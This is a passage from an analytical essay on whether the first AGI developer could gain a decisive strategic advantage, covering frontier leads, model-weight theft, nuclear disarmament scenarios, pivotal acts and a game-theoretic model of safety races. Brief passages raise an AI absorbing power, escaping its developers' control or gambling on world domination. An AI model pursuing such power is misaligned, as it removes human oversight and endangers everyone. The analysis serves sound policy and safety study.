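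The index can't reliably separate close competitors either. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a confidence interval of about 158 to 170. If Epoch AI had counted only statistically significant changes at the top, several of the leads would have been moderately longer.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, are not far behind. Edwards and Emberson, writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, estimated that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the best open model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. When they required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's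 recent pace of 14 points a year.

The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading laboratories also hold back some of their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners were using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. An index based on public results can miss such a lead.

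Short leads so far suggest that several developers can reach the same point within months of each other, but leads of this length may not stay harmless once AI does most of the research. If research ran ten times faster, a seven-week lead would be worth about 16 months of research at the ordinary pace, and a seven-month lead nearly six years. Past leads also arose while developers were selling most of their best models and publishing some of their methods. A developer that expected a runaway could stop doing both, which would make it harder to catch but would also cut off the income that pays for its chips.

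### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The index did speed up, with the frontier rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and this also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. But these changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. A new training method developed by people would be enough to explain the changes.

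Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024. If AI contributed more to research each year and nothing else changed, the line should curve upward. But Brundage and Werner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, so a growing contribution from AI might be keeping the line straight. Equal gains on the index also may not take equal amounts of research. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that the runaway had arguably begun already, and the straight line does not rule out a slow start.

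The laboratories' own figures for how much of their code AI writes would not settle this. They are self-reported, and they measure AI's share of the coding rather than how much faster the whole team works. If coding took up half a team's time and AI did nine-tenths of it instantly, the team would still work less than twice as fast as before.

Diminishing returns would also help rivals, since pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a developer could still gain a large lead if its AI found more efficient ways to train a successor, which might find better ones again, unless those gains shrink too. Nobody has yet shown whether they would, and most of the disagreement about decisive advantages depends on this question.

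### Stolen and copied models

A rival can also steal a trained model instead of developing its own. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no AI company can currently prevent theft by a capable state. They refer to a five-level security scale on which a company at level five could withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. People generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to raise them to level four or five.

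Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But he also thought China had a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories drastically improved their security.

Rivals can copy part of a model's ability through distillation, without breaking into the leader's systems. They send the model many questions and train their own models on the answers. This may close a substantial part of the gap, but it works only while the leader lets outsiders use the model.

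A theft does not necessarily end a lead. The thief still needs chips and skilled staff to run and improve the model, although the model may supply some of the expertise. The stolen copy also includes the leader's progress only up to the day of the theft. Suppose the rival in the earlier example steals the model after two months, when the leader has done 20 ordinary months of extra research. The rival has half the computing power, so it now works five times faster than before, while the leader works ten times faster. Two months later, the leader has done 40 months of extra research and the rival has the equivalent of 30. The theft has closed three-quarters of the gap, but the leader pulls away again unless the rival can steal from it repeatedly.

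Bostrom thought even a rival that watched the leader closely might need months to switch to the leader's approach. A commenter under Grace's summary didn't see why, since anyone with the code could run it. Another commenter answered that a project may take a while to admit that its own approach is losing, and that the code may depend on hardware the thief doesn't have. These obstacles would matter much less to a state that had planned the theft for years and bought the right chips in advance.

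Better AI may also make theft harder. According to *The Epoch Brief*, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Mythos. A thief could have exploited them. The developer with the best bug-finding model has a chance to fix its own vulnerabilities first, so a careful leader might become harder to steal from just as its lead became more valuable. But patching software does not stop an employee from stealing a copy of the model, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat it as an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. They add that a state that could neither steal the model nor catch up might sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

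### Disarming a nuclear state

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage. A state whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike can devastate a rival that tries to subdue it, however good the rival's software is. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a scenario in which AGI lets one nuclear power disable another's arsenal and then threaten it without fear of reprisal.

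Several writers think this is possible. According to LawAI, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to find an adversary's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm its rivals, which none has been able to do for decades without inviting retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing is worthwhile, but they agree that AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. Autonomous weapons might also disable command systems before anyone could respond.

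Almost every part of the attack has to work. Suppose a state has ten nuclear-armed submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one before it fires. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. A breakthrough in finding submarines could raise all ten chances together. But the attacker would still have to deal with missiles in silos and on trucks at the same moment, in an operation it could never have rehearsed against the real target. It is therefore doubtful that any single capability would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the leader might need to gain a very large lead quickly, one that brought new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions.

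Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have been cautious about how much of an advantage building AGI first would bring. RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI "might" bring a significant first-mover advantage through a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, warns of an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Those measures would be of little use unless a state that came second could ride out the period in which it was behind, without being immediately dominated by whoever built AGI first.

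Earlier leads have had mixed results. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. One commenter on Grace's summary thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities in the first year. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A third suggested that a government would decline a gamble with a 50% chance of dominating the world and a 50% chance of destruction, but that an AI indifferent to risk might take it.

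The favourite example of those who think a leading developer could stop its rivals is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. In each case, a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes a comparison between the conquistadors and a country with sole possession of superintelligence. Critics in the reading group answered that the Spanish also had the help of disease, hostages and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AGI could find local allies too. That is a fair reply about how a small force might win, but neither empire could strike back at Spain the way a nuclear state could strike back at its attacker.

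### Stopping rivals and keeping them stopped

The proposed ways to stop rivals need very different amounts of power. A developer might sabotage their computers, coerce their governments, outgrow them until they could no longer afford to compete, or help a government detect and forbid dangerous projects. Coercing a nuclear-armed government takes something close to a decisive strategic advantage. A smaller lead might be enough for sabotage, but only if the victim's government did not retaliate. Helping a government enforce a ban takes the least power, but the government has to agree.

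Whichever way it chooses, the developer has to find the projects it wants to stop. Bostrom thought that authorities could easily monitor very large projects but would struggle to trace small ones designed to be secret from the start. In the reading group's discussion, one commenter doubted that even a dominant AGI could find every small AI hidden somewhere in the world. Another replied that it wouldn't have to, because it could let other AIs exist, watch them and step in only if one became too powerful.

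Stopping rivals also gets harder over time because, as Yudkowsky warned, building AGI takes a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, discussing sabotage between states, point out that developers may eventually be able to advance AI without big data centres. A leader that destroyed its rivals' data centres would then have to keep watching a growing number of smaller sites.

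The leader must also be able to control its own AI to have a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant, for the sake of argument, that an intelligence explosion is likely, but argue that it would also make a loss of control more likely, because developers would be moving quickly and with less caution. Aguirre goes further and expects AGI to absorb power instead of granting it to anyone. Being cautious would also reduce the leader's advantage. If the leader in the four-month example stops its research for three months to check that its AI is safe, it has one month left at ten times the speed, and its advantage falls from 40 ordinary months to 10.

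Unlike a state, a laboratory that planned to act alone would also have to avoid being stopped by its own government. Bostrom expected that great powers would monitor or take over the projects involved if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. In the comments under Grace's summary, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Similarly, Grace wrote that even if the United States could have used the atomic bomb to dominate the world, a small group inside the project would have found that hard to do.

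## How the idea entered the plans of researchers and laboratories

People planned around a decisive lead in AGI years before anyone could say whether one was possible. Researchers at MIRI worked out how a careful project might use the first aligned AGI to end the danger from all later AGIs. Meanwhile, the founders of OpenAI worried about who would control the first AGI and did not want Google to control it. Their writings show fairly well what each group thought, but give much less evidence of whether either got the idea from the other.

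### MIRI reasons backwards

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff reported that they now expected AGI sooner than before, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance. They still thought it quite likely that nobody would have AGI by 2035. But if it came early, new developers would have less time to appear, so the existing ones would matter more. MIRI therefore turned its outreach towards a few groups, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, and was already working on a research project with DeepMind. It also promised to write up its view of the strategic situation to start a discussion with them.

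A short version appeared that December in an appeal for donations. MIRI (2017) started from a good outcome, asked what would most likely have led to it, and repeated the question until it reached something people could work on at the time:

1. Humanity works out what a good long-run future would be, and brings it about.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to improve its judgement and solve the alignment problem in full.
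3. Before the stable period, somebody ends the "acute risk period", during which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe.
4. They end it with some new technology that reduces the risk.
5. They develop the technology by giving AGI systems a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. For this they build a "minimal aligned AGI", with no more capability than the tasks require.
7. The project that builds it has a technological lead and a detailed understanding of how its system solves problems.
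8. Leading developers have deliberately chosen designs that people can understand and align.

MIRI aimed its own research at the last step and left building the AGI to others. It later added a note warning people not to misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned". MIRI wanted developers to work as hard as they could on alignment and to keep the system's capabilities to a minimum, because each extra capability would make alignment harder.

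The project in step seven needs a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. It also needs strong security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good, and it has to keep its research private. MIRI did not think any existing project met all these conditions.

The technology in MIRI's appeal would presumably have had to stop other AGI projects or make them harmless, since the risk it was supposed to end came from AGI. But the appeal does not contain the term "pivotal act", and MIRI did not describe the technology or propose shutting anyone down. MIRI ruled out using the lead to lock in one's own idea of the best future, because it expected anyone who rushed to do this to make catastrophic mistakes. The point of acting was to buy time for everybody to think.

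### The term spreads

MIRI was a small organisation, with a budget of about $1.9 million in 2017, and Arnold recalls in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that "pivotal act" remained a specialist term until MIRI's conversations of late 2021. Critch's experience supports this. He wrote in *Pivotal Act Intentions* that by April 2022 he had heard dozens of people argue that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to destroy its competitors' hardware. He met them in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and the overlapping rationalist community. Some said that a laboratory should "just melt all the chip fabs" but, when he pressed them, said that of course they didn't mean it. At least a dozen did mean it, and told him it was the only morally right thing for a laboratory to do. Critch published his criticism partly to discourage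 the jokes, which he thought could badly frighten people who didn't realise the speaker was exaggerating.

Critch also wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this view, and that he was relieved to find every successful research group he talked to unconvinced by it. This is useful evidence of what people at those companies were willing to tell him, but weaker evidence of what they intended, because a laboratory that planned to disable its rivals would have good reason to keep the plan secret. Critch warned that rivals who learned of such a plan would fear for their safety.

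MIRI has since moved away from the plan it described in 2017, and now campaigns for governments to agree on a halt.

### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

In 2015, OpenAI's founders were already thinking about who would build AGI first. On 25 May, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and a reader included it in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In another email in the collection, Greg Brockman, also a founder, expressed a less competitive hope that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about "humanity winning" instead of any one company.

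The competitor they feared most was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent Musk and Altman an email saying that they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an AGI dictatorship. The Tom's Hardware article misattributes their words to Musk.

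OpenAI (2024) published the full exchange. The founders had agreed that they needed a company to raise money for computing power, and were negotiating over who would run it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman objected that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he currently intended. They argued that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure that let him become a dictator if he chose to. They admitted that they hadn't seriously considered what success would mean, because it had seemed hubristic to do so. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

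Musk had described his terms differently a week earlier. He would control the company at first, but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". At that size he expected to have about a quarter of the influence. OpenAI selected and redacted these emails while defending itself against his lawsuit, so they may not represent the quarrel fairly. More important for the history of the idea, both sides assumed that whoever ran the company might control the world's future.

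Nobody in the exchange proposed using AGI to shut down other projects. But a person can't become a dictator while others can resist him with equally powerful systems, so the founders evidently thought the first AGI might bring something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Sutskever and Brockman concluded that no single person should hold that power.

They still wanted OpenAI to be ahead. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what it needed to do, including "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras might put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. He wrote that with enough money they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

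Nine days later Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a three-stage path. OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a company with its own hardware in 2018, and later become a "government project", which he dated only "??".

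### The promise to step aside

In January 2018 Brockman suggested to Musk that OpenAI adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, a reference to the Cold War slogan of people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. He wrote that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI should make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

About ten weeks later, OpenAI made the same idea a promise in its Charter. It wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Brockman's email probably influenced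 this clause, though nothing in the published exchange confirms it.

The clause is meant to relieve the same pressure as a pivotal act, but by having a trailing developer voluntarily stop competing, which gives the leader time to be careful. If developers made and kept such promises, nobody would need to stop a competitor by force unless it had refused to sign.

OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious competitor that is close to building AGI would be hard to apply in a close race. If OpenAI thought that a competitor it trusted had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and that its own chance was 65%, the competitor would have passed the suggested threshold. But OpenAI could decide that the promise didn't apply yet because it expected to be first, and the competitor might make the same calculation with the numbers reversed. OpenAI also decides for itself whether another project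 is sufficiently safety-conscious, and its founders, who distrusted Google from the start, may be slow to judge any competitor worthy of help.

OpenAI used to cite the clause as a safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented it, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Its present status is less clear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed five principles for OpenAI's work without mentioning the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But Altman did not say that OpenAI was withdrawing the Charter, and the clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That month, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guided its work.

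The closest match to the old clause in the new list is Altman's expectation that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could include a project that is neither ahead of OpenAI nor especially careful, which the old clause did not cover, but the new text doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

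The clause may also no longer apply. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that he personally thought "we're there". If OpenAI already has AGI, no other project can come close to building it first. But the newsletter points out that the launch materials did not show that the model met the Charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

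### From companies to countries

By 2024 writers on AI were applying the same reasoning to states. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that the United States needed a comfortable lead over China, partly for safety. With a two-year lead, it could spend some of that time getting alignment right, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. He expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, much as it had with the atomic bomb. A coalition of democracies could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on who built the technology.

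This argument has the same structure as MIRI's, with a country in place of the careful project. The lead gives the country time to make the system safe, and the system then gives the country enough power to decide what happens to everyone else. Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment at OpenAI and dedicated the essays to Sutskever, so he had certainly been close to people who thought this way, but that doesn't show where he got the argument.

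Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more detailed version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting lead, which might be only temporary, to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported its aims. As more countries joined, its opponents would eventually be better off giving up competing and accepting the same offer.

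Amodei hoped that the rivals would agree, though they would be doing so under pressure from a much stronger opponent. He did not propose that a laboratory act alone or that anyone destroy a rival's computers. But Critch's list of ways to forcibly shut down other AGI projects included demonstrating a powerful capability and then bargaining with competitors to stop "or else", and the Chinese government might see little difference between that and Amodei's entente.

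The national argument also changes what the lead is supposed to protect against. MIRI feared that any developer, whatever its politics, might build an unaligned system. In this part of his essay, Amodei was mainly concerned that autocracies would use powerful AI to dominate others. An American lead over China could prevent that domination but do very little about the risk of an unaligned system, since several American laboratories would still be racing each other. Aschenbrenner's government project would deal with this race by combining the work into a single program, while Amodei's coalition would need some further arrangement.

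Official bodies soon began to describe AGI development as a race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, the government would offer AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and give the industry the highest priority for defence supplies. Congress was free to ignore the recommendation, but it put into an official document an idea that Brockman had raised seven years earlier without giving a date.

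*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, described the goal as global dominance in AI. This was broader than building AGI first. The administration expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and to gain economically and militarily, so it wanted allies to buy American chips and models, and encouraged American developers to release open-weight models. This approach makes sense in a contest for customers, but much less sense for a government that expects a short lead to decide everything, because rival states can use open-weight models too. The Action Plan shows that race language had reached the White House, but not that the administration had accepted the case for a decisive lead.

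### Anthropic's condition for a pause

Even a lead much too small to be decisive can affect how safely a laboratory behaves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

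One defense of the change is Karnofsky's point that waiting may only let a less careful developer build the dangerous system first. A company that is ahead is in a different position, because it can pause, use the time, and still be first.

Under Anthropic's new policy, the lack of a lead is a reason to continue. Leads have so far been short, so the condition for pausing will often not be met. If all the leading developers adopted the same rule, none of them would have to pause when they were level, which is also when each has the strongest reason to hurry. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, makes being behind a careful competitor the reason to stop.

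The change makes an important safety decision at Anthropic depend on the company's position in the race. It doesn't show that Anthropic plans to stop its rivals, because a company that only wanted to keep its customers could adopt the same rule.

### Warnings about thinking in races

Some researchers objected to this way of thinking well before governments took it up. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one. A government or company that keeps hearing it is in a race has less reason to talk to the other side and more reason to cut corners, even if the other side wasn't racing to begin with. Its preparations then persuade the other side that the race is real. They also warned that a winner could hold a dangerous concentration of power. They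 wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

Haydn Belfield, another Cambridge researcher, gave two historical examples in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). The physicist Leó Szilárd helped persuade the American government to work on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942, but the Manhattan Project continued. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s, when he and his colleagues believed that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40. Both men were thoughtful people trying to prevent a disaster, but they helped to speed up a competition that their own side was winning.

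These examples fit the national argument better than the contest between laboratories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish results and sell products, so each can see roughly how close the others are. A foreign government's intentions are harder to know. The Chinese plan that alarmed Musk in 2017 was, in OpenAI's summary, about agriculture, manufacturing, security and surveillance. An ambitious plan to lead in those fields is not evidence of a programme to build AGI first. But Szilárd could not have known in 1939 that Germany would give up, and doing nothing would have been a serious risk. Belfield's examples are a reason to keep checking whether the rival is still racing, but they don't show that the initial decision to race was wrong.

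In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who summarised Bostrom's book, criticised her own community for spending years on plans to build a godlike machine that would save the world, while dismissing the idea of persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. Yet societies have held back valuable technologies before, such as human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, often without a treaty or a world government. She also denied that a race for dangerous AI has to work like an ordinary arms race, because there is nothing to gain by winning if the winner's own system is likely to kill everyone.

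Four years later, some of the people trying to build AGI were talking about slowing down. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI was discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

### Did the idea cause the race?

The term "pivotal act" can't have started the race, because Altman already wanted to beat Google in 2015 and the term became popular only in late 2021. MIRI may still have had some influence before then. By 2017 it was collaborating with DeepMind and was on good terms with OpenAI, and some of the labs' founders had presumably read Bostrom on decisive advantages. But this contact doesn't show whether MIRI persuaded the labs, the labs persuaded MIRI, or both drew an obvious conclusion from the same starting point.

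Money is a strong competing explanation, since companies also race to sell phones and medicines without expecting the winner to rule the world. In the "dictatorship" email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not resisted Musk's demand for control sooner. Musk's complaints were often about relevance. He told the others in January 2018 that everyone except Google risked being "consigned to irrelevance", which the head of any struggling technology company might say. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) credits the rivalry between those two companies with hastening the generative AI boom.

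Commercial rivalry doesn't explain everything, though. Ordinary companies don't need to promise to help a competitor finish first, and their founders don't fall out over which of them might become a dictator. Altman thinks the prospect of control affects how people behave. He wrote in April 2026, according to Euronews, that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution he saw was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. As the head of a leading laboratory, he has an interest in sounding willing to refuse such power, but he is also well placed to know what his competitors fear.

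Critch can therefore be right that the laboratories rejected pivotal acts, even though many of their leaders accepted the premise that the first AGI will bring decisive power. People who accept this premise can conclude that they must use that power to stop other developers, that nobody should have it, or that their own country must get it before China does. Only the first conclusion calls for a pivotal act in Critch's sense, and in published sources it appears among people around MIRI but not in any laboratory's stated plans. Competitors have reason to hurry in all three cases, because they can't be sure what the winner will conclude after winning.

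## How the fear of losing lowers safety

A competitor in a hurry can save time by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how far safety would fall depending on how close the race is, how many teams are in it and how much each minds losing. *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and several later models build on it.

### The rules of the race

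In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

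A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with dropping precautions. At µ = 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest if it drops all its precautions and the strongest keeps all of its own. At µ = 10, skill almost always decides the race, and taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning very little.

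The teams' safety levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team could do better by changing only its own level. Real teams might reach this equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### What the teams know

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Since the teams know nothing that distinguishes one from another, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

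Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing gains it es, and the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

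es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is above 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', weak teams choose less safety than strong ones. A team wins if all n − 1 others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A weak team will probably lose, so it has little to fear from making its own AI more dangerous. Balancing gain against loss for every value of x gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is s = x/2. The stronger team still wins, because safety rises only half as fast as capability. The better of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67%.

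If every team's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap between the best team and the second best, Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without letting the second team overtake it. If the leader chooses s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to win. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1. The average gap between two teams is 1/3, so at e = 1 the risk is again 67%.

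These rules give the following risks of disaster when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to weigh a cut in safety against all the races it might be in, including many that it would win anyway, where the cut would only add danger. A team that knows more can cut safety just when doing so helps it win, which is when it is weak if information is private, or when the top two teams are close if information is public.

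Public information can be safer or riskier than private information, depending on the other numbers. At e = 0.5, public information is safer because a team that is far behind can see that catching up isn't worth the danger. With two teams, the gap is more than 0.5 in a quarter of all races, and the leader then takes every precaution. But when skill matters a lot, public information is riskier. For two teams with µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is zero with no information, 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. Private information is less risky here because a weak winner is very unlikely, since both teams have to be weak, while a near-tie can happen at any level of skill.

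Today's laboratories can see each other's released AI systems but not the ones held back, so their situation is between private and public information. They are certainly no longer in the state of ignorance in which teams in the model are safest.

### Expecting to be shut down

Enmity in this model can exist without dislike. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes two sources of it. Two states may already be rivals, as the United States and Germany were when American physicists were working on the atomic bomb. Or losing may do a state a lot of harm, whoever wins. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks to build the next fighter jet first, because coming second is only slightly worse.

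A planned pivotal act raises enmity because it makes losing the race worse, even when the winner is a friendly laboratory with a safe AGI. If this raises both teams' enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from 42% to 67% with public information, and from 0% to 50% with no information.

The second team's fear of being shut down also lowers the leader's safety. The model gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation of s = Δ/e uses only the second team's. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the second team's enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. If the second team's enmity rises to 1 because it expects the leader to use a safe AI to shut it down, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%.

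This happens even if the rival only suspects the plan, so secrecy helps only if nobody guesses. A leader can lower its rival's enmity by promising to share the benefits or leave the rival's laboratory alone, if the rival believes the promise. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge.

Low enmity may not be enough to ensure safety. At e = 0 the model's teams take every precaution, because each knows that the others will too. Real developers may wish each other well and still hurry, because each thinks the others are careless. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both fear careless developers, and their concerns don't depend on enmity.

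### A game that ends with the first AI

The race in the model ends when one team builds an AI. If that AI is safe, everybody collects their payoff and no later project can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore assume that either the winner ends the race or all later projects are harmless. A pivotal act is supposed to end the race, but it might fail.

If later projects continued, each would add to the total risk. But being first would also be less valuable, because the winner couldn't protect its success from the next team's mistake, so each team would have less reason to cut corners. The model can't show which effect would be larger.

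The model also leaves out retaliation and bargaining. A team that is about to lose, or its government, might sabotage the leader instead of cutting its own safety. The teams could also agree to divide the prize. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to escape the equilibrium, but their model doesn't let teams make any.

Two further simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic about companies. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas a real laboratory might become much more careful when it sees that its next system could be dangerous. Precautions in the model also only slow a team down, whereas a real company may lose customers if it has a reputation for accidents. These objections are weaker if the danger appears suddenly or if customers can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

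### The number of teams

With no information or public information, every extra team makes the race more dangerous. At e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% with no information and from 67% to 83% with public information. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so loses less by being unsafe, and the top two are likely to be closer together.

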